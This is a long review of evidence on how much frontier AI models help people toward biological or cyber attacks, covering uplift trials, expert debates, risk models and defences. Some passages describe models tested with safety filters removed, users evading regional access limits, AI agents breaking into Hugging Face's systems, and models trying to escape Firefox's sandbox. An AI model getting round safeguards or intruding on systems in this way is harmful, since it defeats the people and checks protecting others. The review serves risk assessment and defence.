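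The search was fast because it relied on predictions instead of experiments. Nobody made any of these molecules, so nobody knows how many are as toxic as predicted. If only 1% of the predictions were right, the list would contain 400 extremely poisonous molecules, but a chemist would have to make and test the molecules on the list to find out which ones they were.

A new poison is also of little use to an attacker who cannot make existing ones. The exercise involved chemicals, which cannot spread from person to person as some diseases do. It is good evidence that AI can quickly generate dangerous ideas, but it does not measure uplift, because the people who ran it were professionals using their own software, and nobody compared them with chemists working without AI.

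### Planning with early chatbots

The research organisation RAND (2024) tested whether language models helped people plan a biological attack. Teams of researchers played the attackers, some with a language model and the internet, others with only the internet. Experts rated how workable the plans were, and the ratings showed no statistically significant difference between the two groups. The models' answers mostly repeated what anyone could find online. RAND concluded that models of that generation did not substantially increase the risk from attack planning.

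According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), OpenAI reached a similar result with 100 participants. Its GPT-4 model made participants' answers slightly more accurate at most, and the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

Neither result shows that the uplift was zero. If plans vary a lot from team to team, an experiment can easily miss a modest improvement. RAND wanted to repeat the exercise with more models, more researchers and less unnecessary variation. Both experiments also tested models that are now several generations old, and neither involved carrying out a plan.

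### Novices and experts on paper

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect with models from 2025. The study tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on eight sets of in silico (computer-based) problems relevant to biosecurity. Ten of them, who had no science background, answered written questions over two months, sometimes with AI and sometimes with only the internet. The other 47 had a technical background and did longer computing tasks, usually one each, with up to 13 hours for the most involved.

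The odds of a novice answering correctly were 4.16 times as high with AI as with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Odds compare right answers with wrong ones, and here they were roughly 1:5 with AI and 1:19 without it. Accuracy, the share of all answers that were right, was about three and a half times as high with AI, at just over 17% compared with about 5%. The improvement is large, but novices with AI still got more than four in five problems wrong.

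Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. On one of these, about troubleshooting virology experiments, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts without AI scored 22%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, whereas the novices had ample time, so the experts might have scored higher with more time.

The models often did better alone than when novices used them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49%, experts 33% and novices with AI 25%. Many novices must have asked poor questions or rejected good answers. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so a novice could get more out of the same models by trusting them more.

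The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard short questions, on which novices with AI scored 28% and the best model 21%. A few participants found questions from the exam in full online. Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on it early, but some of the novices' advantage may have come from searching rather than working well with AI.

Novices showed no gain from AI on one of the eight sets, a long virology problem, where they scored 58% without it and 53% with it. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because everyone had received the most important scientific paper on the subject. If they are right, much of what AI adds on paper is help finding the right source, and the advantage disappears when somebody supplies that source. The comparison was imperfect, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused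 some requests.

Novices in both groups were far too sure of themselves. When they said they were 100% confident, those with AI were right about 45% of the time and those without it about 35%. Such mistakes matter more in a laboratory, where one can waste weeks of work, than on a written test, where it loses a few marks.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty with the models' safeguards, and they take this as a sign that safeguards barely hinder misuse. The figure probably understates how well the safeguards work against someone who openly wants a weapon, because it relies on participants mentioning any problems they had, and because some of the questions were general biology that a model has little reason to refuse.

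Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI may be lowering the barrier of specialised expertise and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Their results support the claim about expertise, but a test at a computer cannot show whether someone has the practical know-how. They call the effect in real laboratories an urgent open question.

Some companies still rely on paper tests when they release a model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans with help from either the new Beam model or Kimi K3, an existing model from another developer. The trial included no laboratory work and was too small for statistical significance. Using Kimi K3 as the baseline, rather than the internet, is sensible for testing whether releasing Beam adds to existing risk. But if both models help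 novices a great deal, the comparison would show almost no uplift. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the research non-profit Active Site ran the largest laboratory trial so far, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological subject. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

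The participants came to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 sessions of four hours each, over eight weeks. They received a goal for each task but no instructions. Three core tasks, which one could loosely call maintenance, assembly and production, represented the main stages of making a virus, with low-risk materials in place of dangerous ones. There was also a warm-up task and a measurement task. The table combines the main result with the rates for separate tasks in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

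| Task | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 82% | 78% |
| Maintenance (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembly (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row shows the result that Hong and colleagues chose in advance as their main one. Four people with AI completed all the core tasks, compared with five without it. If AI had no effect, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about three times in four (P = 0.759).

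So few people succeeded that the trial was too small to rule out a useful effect from AI. Hong and colleagues had planned it assuming that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it, while experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it. Two more successes in the AI group would have put that group ahead. At the low success rates observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

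Other results suggest that AI helped a little. The largest difference was on the maintenance task, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without (P = 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 threshold). Among the 128 people who attended almost every session, the figures were 80% and 63% (P = 0.025). The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days earlier and in fewer attempts. Testing several tasks and subgroups makes it more likely that one result will cross the threshold by luck, but here the success rate, speed and number of attempts were all better with AI.

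Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps and found the AI group ahead on 21. People can reach a late step only if they have passed the earlier ones, so a lead at the start of a task tends to persist until the end. The 21 steps are therefore weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be.

To get a more precise figure, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. For the average novice on the core tasks, Active Site puts the multiple between 0.69 and 2.4. At the lower end, AI makes people less likely to succeed. At the upper end, AI would raise the completion rate for the core tasks from 6.6% to about 16%, which would matter a great deal if many people were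 trying.

Between the second week and the eighth, participants who had the models became less convinced that they were helping, while those who had only the internet became more convinced that the models would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at the maintenance task. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have made it easier to diagnose the problem with a model.

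According to METR (2026), which evaluates AI models and whose researcher helped lead the trial, the outcome surprised most of the experts and forecasters, and several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. The experts and forecasters had reason to expect more help from AI because, earlier in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The participants could use o3, but it was not as useful to beginners who could not tell which questions to ask as it was to experts who could write careful ones.

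Participants in the trial had a working laboratory, safety training and a stock of materials. An attacker would have to obtain these, perhaps despite checks such as the screening of DNA orders, and would also have to combine tasks that the trial kept separate. But an attacker might have a year instead of 156 hours, some relevant training and a model from late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

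### Ten people at Los Alamos

A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, produced a result more favourable to AI. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a common but complex procedure lasting about three days. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet.

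On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without had finished. A final check found the intended product in samples from three people with AI and two without. By either measure, the difference after two attempts was one person. Experts also gave brief help to anyone who was stuck, which a lone attacker would not have. Romero-Severson and colleagues regard the results as consistent with uplift but do not claim to have shown it.

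The observations of how people used AI are more informative than the totals. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to avoid this problem, but its answers were so long and detailed that they slowed people down. An experienced technician would have ignored the mistaken instruction and most of the detail.

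### Tacit knowledge or wrong advice

Active Site's result has two possible explanations. Laboratory work may depend mainly on tacit knowledge, such as a cook's ability to hear that onions are about to burn, which is hard to describe in a recipe. In that case, a chatbot cannot supply much of what a novice lacks. The other possibility is that the models of mid-2025 gave bad advice. This is more worrying because each new generation of models can give better advice, while a novice's manual skills don't improve with each new model.

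A reanalysis of the trial supports the second explanation, at least in part. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers from RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio read the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks, looking closely at the assembly task. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to choose the right components and a suitable method. They could do this entirely on a computer, so it is the part of laboratory work where a language model should be most able to help a novice.

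The original records showed that 60 of the 77 people in the AI group requested materials, but only 12 completed the task. The notebooks show that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt and four more used a right combination with the wrong method, so only 29 could have succeeded. The requests alone would suggest that 44 people knew what to do but lacked the manual skill, because 56 had requested the right materials. However, many of those 56 had also requested wrong components.

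The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore about 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original records. Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as an upper figure, because people who chose the wrong components might also have failed at the bench. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models often recommended the wrong components for this task. It was also the only one of the five tasks on which the AI group did worse than the internet group.

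If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the assembly task instead of 12. That would have been 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group. The other two core tasks would have been as hard as before, but if completion of all three had risen in the same proportion, it would have gone from about 5% to 11%. Correct advice could therefore have produced noticeable uplift in this trial, but most novices would still have failed.

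Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written questions better. They expect that a new trial could show more uplift. Better advice does not guarantee more uplift, since 17 of the 29 people who had a workable plan still failed to carry it out.

People who consider tacit knowledge a barrier would predict those 17 failures. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that people learn laboratory skills from hands-on mentors, not by reading. Delicate work depends on muscle memory and on what a person has learned to see and feel, little of which appears in the text that models learn from. An experienced colleague can watch a beginner and correct a movement that the beginner does not know is wrong and may not think to mention to a chatbot.

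An analysis from the University of Cambridge argues that AI could help design a weapon, but developers would still have to test repeatedly in the real world, and many difficulties arise in moving from design to physical work. How much AI helps also depends on what a group can already do. History supports this caution. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, facilities and trained scientists, yet its attempts at biological weapons in the 1990s failed. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) argues that even state programmes struggled to turn written knowledge into working weapons, because much of the know-how they needed was held by experienced people and by teams that had worked together for years.

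Critics of the barrier do not deny that such knowledge exists. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They and their co-authors at SecureBio, who have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, estimate how long each kind takes to learn:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
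| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but they claim that the simplest forms of biological misuse do not require it. A security policy that relies on inexperience therefore depends on people lacking skills they can learn in weeks or months. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students, including high-school pupils, enter the iGEM competition in engineering biological systems each year.

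These figures show that many people can learn laboratory skills, but most of them learn over years, with teachers, in laboratories where others have already got everything working. The critics have better evidence in Active Site's trial, where more than half of the people without AI succeeded at the maintenance task. Experts had expected that task to be hard because scientists usually learn it from a mentor. Hong and colleagues say the result challenges the assumption that the task is difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge. The production task better supports the defenders, since at least four in five people failed at it with or without AI.

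Another criticism is that the tests companies use to decide whether a model is safe may create a false sense of security if they assume that a lack of tacit knowledge will stop attackers. Brent and McKelvey (2025) give this warning in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His case shows that a determined person can sometimes overcome that lack. It doesn't show how many others tried and gave up, and making a chemical explosive may be a poor guide to working with living organisms.

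Both sides accept that manual routines can be learned and that expert judgement takes years to develop. They disagree about how much judgement an attacker needs, which a trial with harmless tasks can measure only indirectly. They also disagree about how much of an expert's judgement a model can put into words. Some of that judgement may be unwritten only because nobody had a reason to record it, and a model that has read thousands of accounts of failed experiments might reconstruct it. Physical skills are harder to teach through text.

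A repeat of the trial with models from 2026 would help separate the two explanations. If the models gave correct advice and still only about 6% of novices completed the core tasks, the defenders would have a much stronger case. If completion rose to 20% or 30%, wrong advice would look like the main reason for the 2025 result. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university biology could benefit more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

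### Five cases among working scientists

There is very little public evidence of people using AI in work that could contribute to biological weapons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases that the company considers worrying. Anthropic is, as far as it knows, the first private company to publish such evidence about its own products. Three cases involved viruses and two involved toxins. All the users were working scientists in places where Anthropic does not offer its models, and several had links to state-supported research. Anthropic withheld their names and institutions, and it does not claim that any of them intended harm.

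The help they received varied widely. In one virus project, Anthropic's safeguards blocked every request related to a grant application, although Claude later helped edit the project's written results. In another, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but only with older, weaker models, because the safeguards on stronger ones block such work. Anthropic judges that this researcher gained little, mostly clerical help with analysing data and some help with designing studies.

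In the third virus case, a much more capable model, Claude Opus 5, drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, including the main hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plans. The two toxin projects used Claude to help design molecules on a computer and went ahead largely unhindered. The safeguards are designed to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, not to stop specialists from studying new molecules that might become medicines or poisons.

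The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* suggested that nothing else in the company's report may be as worrisome as these cases. "Blocked" fits the grant application in the first case but not the toxin projects, which continued until Anthropic banned the accounts. The word "possible" is also important. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that one cannot tell from these cases whether the research had any connection to a weapons programme. To judge that, he would look at the scientists' publications, institutions and funding, and at other evidence that the country has such a programme.

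Koblentz also offered innocent explanations for details that look suspicious. The pathogens in the cases already cause illness in parts of the world, so scientists have good reason to study them. Armed forces, including those of the United States, fund infectious disease research to protect their troops. The scientists' efforts to hide their identities and locations could indicate secret work, but people who want the best tools for their careers might do the same. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

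The cases show that trained scientists want these models for research with both peaceful and harmful uses, and that some will go to considerable trouble to get them. They provide no evidence about novices. They also don't show how much faster or better the scientists worked, because nobody knows what they would have done without Claude. A virologist can write a grant application unaided, and saving a few weeks of writing may make little difference when the experiments take years. Help choosing and designing those experiments could matter much more. Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that its 2025 models could not meaningfully assist a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer give the same assurance about its current models.

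## Why the size of AI's contribution is disputed

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) is a clear early statement of the case that AI adds less than people fear. The researchers reviewed the public evidence and called biological harm from AI "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", but they warned readers not to treat the review as a dismissal of the danger. Four of the 13 researchers worked for Cohere or Mistral, which build language models, and the others worked for universities and research institutes.

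The case that AI adds little to misuse risk rests on four claims: that the information was available before AI, that AI cannot do the hardest steps, that high test scores do not carry over to real tasks, and that few people want to cause mass harm. Evidence since 2024 has weakened the claim about information much more than the claim about hard steps.

### Information that was already available

According to Peppin and colleagues, the language models of 2024 gave attackers little that they could not find online. An early study suggested otherwise. In it, small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack, but there was no comparison group with only the internet, so the study could not measure how much the chatbots helped. RAND and OpenAI ran experiments with such a group, and neither found a statistically significant difference. One consultancy, Gryphon Scientific,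 took part in both experiments and in an early one by Anthropic, so the results were not fully independent.

Public information can still be hard to find and put together. Tax law is public, for example, yet many people pay an accountant. Zhang and colleagues tested novices who could all search the internet, and those who also had AI answered far more questions correctly. Experts who tested Claude Mythos Preview for Anthropic in 2026 found that it could compress weeks of reading across several fields into a single session. Most of that material was presumably public, but the time saved is still a real advantage.

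The size of the advantage also depends on the year of the baseline. Anthropic compares its models with the tools people had in 2023, when AI was much weaker. Reflection made its comparison with another recent model, which will usually give a smaller figure, though both figures can be right.

### Hard steps that AI does not do

An attacker who has the right information still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access. They knew of no experiment testing whether better information led to success at later stages. Active Site has since run a laboratory trial with harmless materials, in which AI did not significantly change how many novices completed the core tasks. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina expects physical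 laboratory work to remain necessary for the foreseeable future.

When every step of an undertaking must succeed, the overall chance of success can depend heavily on the hardest step. Suppose there are five steps, four with a 50% chance of success each and one with a 1% chance. The whole undertaking succeeds 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0625% of the time, or once in 1,600 attempts.

| What AI does | First four steps | Fifth step | Whole undertaking |
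|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% each | 1% | 0.0625% |
| Makes the first four steps certain | 100% each | 1% | 1% |
| Helps only with the fifth step | 50% each | 16% | 1% |
| Does both | 100% each | 16% | 16% |

Making the first four steps certain raises the chance of success sixteenfold, but 99 attempts in 100 still fail. One person can therefore call AI's contribution huge while another calls success unlikely, even if they agree on every number.

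Whether a 1% chance is reassuring depends partly on how many people try. If ten people make one attempt each, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 0.6% to almost 10%. The last row of the table shows another reason for caution. Once the easier steps are certain, any later increase in the chance of completing the hard step raises the overall chance of success by the same amount.

The example can also exaggerate AI's contribution, because it allows only one try at each step. If people can try every step up to five times, then even without AI they will get through each of the first four steps about 97% of the time, and the whole attempt will succeed 4.3% of the time. If AI made those four steps certain, the overall success rate would rise only to 4.9%. AI may therefore save a patient attacker a lot of time without adding much to the chance of success, but the same help could appear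 as a large uplift in a trial with a short deadline.

### High scores and flawed plans

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) separates three questions about misuse: whether a system can do something harmful, how well it does it, and whether people use it that way in practice. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, can help answer the first two questions but not the third.

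A good test score can also be a misleading measure of performance. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview scored 57% on a virology test that included pictures, while experts averaged 22%. The company also asked biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience to write a complete laboratory plan for a difficult, published virology procedure. Six had only the internet, ten also had Claude Opus 4.6, and 12 had Mythos Preview. The model wrote five more plans without a biologist, so 28 of the 33 plans came from people.

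Graders checked each plan for 18 errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Plans written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these errors, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6, and were significantly better than those from the internet-only group. But nobody produced a complete plan, and the best one had two fatal errors. A plan with fewer fatal errors still fails unless the person carrying it out notices and corrects those that remain.

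In a separate trial, ten biologists had up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic biological scenario with Mythos Preview. Graders judged that no plan both relied heavily on the model's help and was likely to succeed. The model often elaborated on unworkable ideas instead of challenging them. The plans were flawed, but the trial had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the model improved them.

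When Anthropic assessed a later model, Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026, it gave less weight to impressive test results because AI tends to perform less well in real settings. The company has seen this most clearly in software engineering and believes it also holds in biology. Its belief about biology is a judgment rather than a measurement, and it favours a lower risk rating for the company's own product. Anthropic also acknowledges that it could not test the model's designs in a laboratory, so they might have been better or worse than they looked.

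Benchmarks can also understate what a model can do. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of Anthropic's chemical and biological (CB) tests, examines a test in which people and models designed biological sequences. It estimates that the people had two to ten times the model's resources, measured in money. If a larger computing budget would have raised the model's score, the test understated its ability.

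The gap between tests and real tasks is probably smaller for cyberattacks than for biological attacks. An exploit that works on a copy of a program will generally work on another machine with the same version and protections, whereas a biological plan that satisfies a grader may still fail in the laboratory.

### How trials can mislead

Trials with human participants avoid some of these problems, but luck can easily distort the results of small ones. Suppose AI doubles people's chance of success from 20% to 40%, and a trial has ten people with AI and ten without. In about 22% of such trials, the AI group would do no better than the other group. If AI made no difference and everyone had a 20% chance, the AI group would still have at least two more successes in about 20% of trials.

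Small differences in trial conditions matter too. In the virology planning trials, biologists using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 fatal errors, while those using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Both groups had 16 hours of working time, but Anthropic gave the Opus 4.5 group four days to use it instead of three, so the result is poor evidence that the newer model was less helpful.

Large trials are slow. By METR's count, four new leading models launched while Active Site's trial was running. Companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. METR proposes running large trials perhaps twice a year, with several models in each, and using the results to check the quicker tests that companies run on every model. This assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a trial later finds a problem, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people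 have downloaded it.

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, which METR compares with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading sets of biology test questions. Staff were harder to find than money, because preparing and running the trial took four people more than a year. Repeating it should be easier. Experts used to disagree about how much novices could do without AI, but the trial's comparison group now provides a measured baseline for judging later results.

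Trials also measure what people get from a model, which may be less than it can offer. Many of Active Site's participants never sent the models a picture. In the virology planning trial, the plans Anthropic's model wrote alone averaged 4.0 fatal errors, slightly fewer than the plans it wrote with biologists. Attackers might learn to use a model better over several months, or somebody might build tools that make the model easier to use. METR therefore thinks a trial could underestimate real effects, but says nobody yet knows whether such trials err more toward underestimating or overestimating them.

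Safeguards also make AI's contribution harder to measure. The novices at Active Site used models without their usual filters, and Anthropic's testers used versions with the safeguards removed. Such trials show what a model can do, but overstate what an ordinary user can get from the public version. Results from trials with the safeguards on, however, will not apply to an attacker who obtains an unrestricted model. An unrestricted version may also differ in other ways. Anthropic suspects that the version of Claude Mythos 5.1 it tested may have been more prone to unrealistic plans than the public one.

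### Whose uplift matters

Very few people want to kill on a large scale, so even a big increase in ability might lead to few attacks. This objection is much weaker for cybercrime, where many people have a financial motive. The objection is hard to test for mass killing because, as Goldstein and Sastry note, attackers try to keep their activities secret and their intentions are difficult to establish.

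If willing attackers are rare, it matters whether AI mainly helps novices or experts. Suppose one person in a million would carry out a biological attack if they could. A country of 100 million people would have 100 such people. If only 100,000 people in the country were trained biologists, the expected number of willing biologists would be 0.1. Novices would then account for more of the risk unless biologists were at least 1,000 times as likely to succeed as novices.

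Such a ratio is possible if a novice's chance is close to zero. In some groups of experts, a larger share may also be willing than the example assumes. States can employ scientists to build weapons, and Aum Shinrikyo's members included trained scientists. US investigators attributed the deadly letter attacks of 2001 to a government biodefence researcher.

Experts should benefit from a model before novices can, which is another reason to watch them. If safety policies require action only once novices start succeeding in trials, experts may already have had dangerous help for years. METR wants researchers to pilot trials now that measure how much models help experts, although experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define when the task is new research.

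The strongest evidence so far comes from a defensive exercise in Anthropic's June assessment. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a way to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility.

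Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5. These estimates were opinions, since no team did the exercise without the model. The saving applied only to planning. If a project needed another 500 working days in the laboratory, cutting planning from 72.5 days to two would shorten the whole project by about an eighth.

Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 in September with two specialists and three non-specialists. The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart. The specialists were still better at noticing subtle technical problems. More generally, users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward.

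Such errors may also make people overrate how much AI helps them. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most in subjects they knew least, but Anthropic reports that one of them suggested they had this impression because people have trouble recognising mistakes outside their own field. Scientists who move into a neighbouring field may therefore be among the people to watch, because they know enough to use a model well but lack a specialist's knowledge.

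Anthropic concluded that neither Mythos 5 nor Mythos 5.1 could replace the few world-leading specialists needed for a new biological weapon. It said this judgment was much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially increase their chances of success. The conclusion depends partly on how the threshold is worded. In April, the threshold covered models that "significantly help" such teams, and Anthropic accepted that, taken literally, this already described many models. By June, the threshold was whether a model could substitute for the scarce specialists, so a model that saves experts months of work can still fall below it.

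*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably falls below the risk threshold, but objects that this judgment relied on the opinions of possibly fewer than ten experts. The small number matters because experts can disagree widely. In Anthropic's results, two of the three chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1 put it on a par with a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it zero. The review also criticizes Anthropic for not having outsiders check its chemical and biological findings, as it did for some other risks.

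### Cyber losses in dollars

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) try to replace arguments over words such as "significant" with estimates of expected loss. They modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, using the same four factors as the simple model of expected harm: attackers, attempts, chance of success and loss. In their model, as in the five-step example, an attack succeeds only if every required step succeeds.

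The calculation starts with a baseline for a world without useful AI, drawn from police, company and media reports. Experts then estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could do particular benchmark tasks, giving a best guess, a range and their confidence in that range. A computer repeatedly picks values from one expert's ranges and multiplies them. The average across many runs and all the experts is the expected annual loss in dollars.

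For AI as it stood in autumn 2025, modelled losses were above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest proportional increase was in phishing by amateurs, because AI can research victims and write personal messages. AI did not consistently favour either unskilled or skilled attackers, and no single factor explained the increases. The number of attempts per attacker was never the most important factor, which is surprising if Hultquist is right that AI mainly adds speed and scale. The reasons given were that more attempts increase the risk of arrest and need more equipment.

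Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on smaller firms. Murray and colleagues approached 43 people, and nine agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts, and one human checked the answers for implausible values. In the scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts predicted much larger increases in total losses, in some cases more than ten times as large. The simulated experts may therefore have underestimated the increases in the other scenarios, although the human experts could equally have overestimated the increase in theirs. One human expert apparently overlooked the baseline and estimated a value with AI that was only a third of it.

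Expected losses fell in two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. In the simulated experts' assessments, the AI of 2025 might hinder skilled attackers. The falls also came partly from how the assessments expressed uncertainty. For quantities such as losses, the method calculates the average as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. Suppose the baseline loss is most likely $5 million but could range from $1 million to $100 million. The average is about $20 million. If a simulated expert keeps the same most likely value but narrows the range to $3–7 million, the average drops to $5 million, even though AI has not made the typical attack less harmful.

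Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and see more value in comparing scenarios and finding out where experts disagree. Their figures for AI in use are out of date because they describe models from before Mythos Preview. They also give figures for an AI that can reliably do every task in the two benchmarks, which show significantly higher losses and may be closer to the present.

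Both sets assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders do not respond. The method could include access as another factor. If only one attacker in ten had unrestricted access to the AI and the others gained nothing from it, the extra losses due to AI would be about a tenth as large.

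## Which defences and controls still work

Murray and colleagues estimate losses on the assumption that defenders do not respond to AI. But defenders can use the same models to search their own software for vulnerabilities, and companies and governments can limit who uses the models. Whether an older defence becomes less effective depends on what it relies on.

| Defence | What it relies on | Effect of AI agents |
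|---|---|---|
| Long encryption keys | Too many possible keys to try | None on the key itself, though agents may find mistakes in the software around it |
| Limits on login attempts | The device counts the tries | Small: a better guesser still gets only ten |
| Removing a flaw | The owner installs the fix | None on that flaw, though agents may find others |
| Several barriers in a row | The attacker needs a flaw in each | Weaker, but still useful |
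| Signatures of known attacks | New attacks resemble old ones | Weaker, because agents can vary their methods |
| Staff who look for intruders | Intruders take hours or days | Weaker against an agent that needs minutes |
| Updating after several weeks | Attackers are slow to write exploits | Much weaker |

Removing a whole family of flaws works especially well. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes one such repair to the Firefox browser. Outside researchers had found several ways past the barrier that isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, all of which abused the same feature of the browser's code. Mozilla locked that feature so that nothing could alter it, rather than fixing the flaws one by one. When Mozilla later had AI models attack the browser, it found many attempts at this kind of escape in their logs, and the lock had stopped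 them. A better model may still escape, but only by a different route.

Firefox also has several barriers in a row, so one serious flaw is usually not enough to take over a computer. If an attacker has to get past three barriers and has a 20% chance at each, the chance of passing all three is 0.8%. If AI doubles the chance at each barrier to 40%, the overall chance rises eightfold, to 6.4%. Three barriers are still much better than one, but their combined protection weakens faster than that of any single barrier.

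Defenders can also replace defences that look for familiar attacks. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's monitoring system used a language model to sort security alerts, and a combination of signals revealed the intrusion. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents had spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

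### Firefox's 423 fixes

Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in April 2026, almost 20 times the 2025 monthly average of 21.5 (Security Boulevard, *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month*, 2026).

Claude Mythos Preview found 271 of the 423 flaws, and Mozilla fixed those 271 in a single release. Outsiders reported another 41. Mozilla found the other 111 itself, about a third with Mythos Preview, a third with other AI models and a third with methods such as fuzzing. Mozilla therefore used AI to find about 345 of the flaws, or four in five.

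Of the 271 flaws, Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, which means that ordinary behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. It rated 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla does not usually check whether an attacker could exploit a flaw. It assumes that certain types of crash are exploitable with enough effort, so the 180 flaws are not all proven ways to take over a computer.

Mozilla had tried earlier models, such as GPT-4, but they raised too many false alarms. The newer agents could write and run a test for each suspected flaw, then discard those the test did not confirm. People still had to repair every flaw properly, and more than 100 contributed code.

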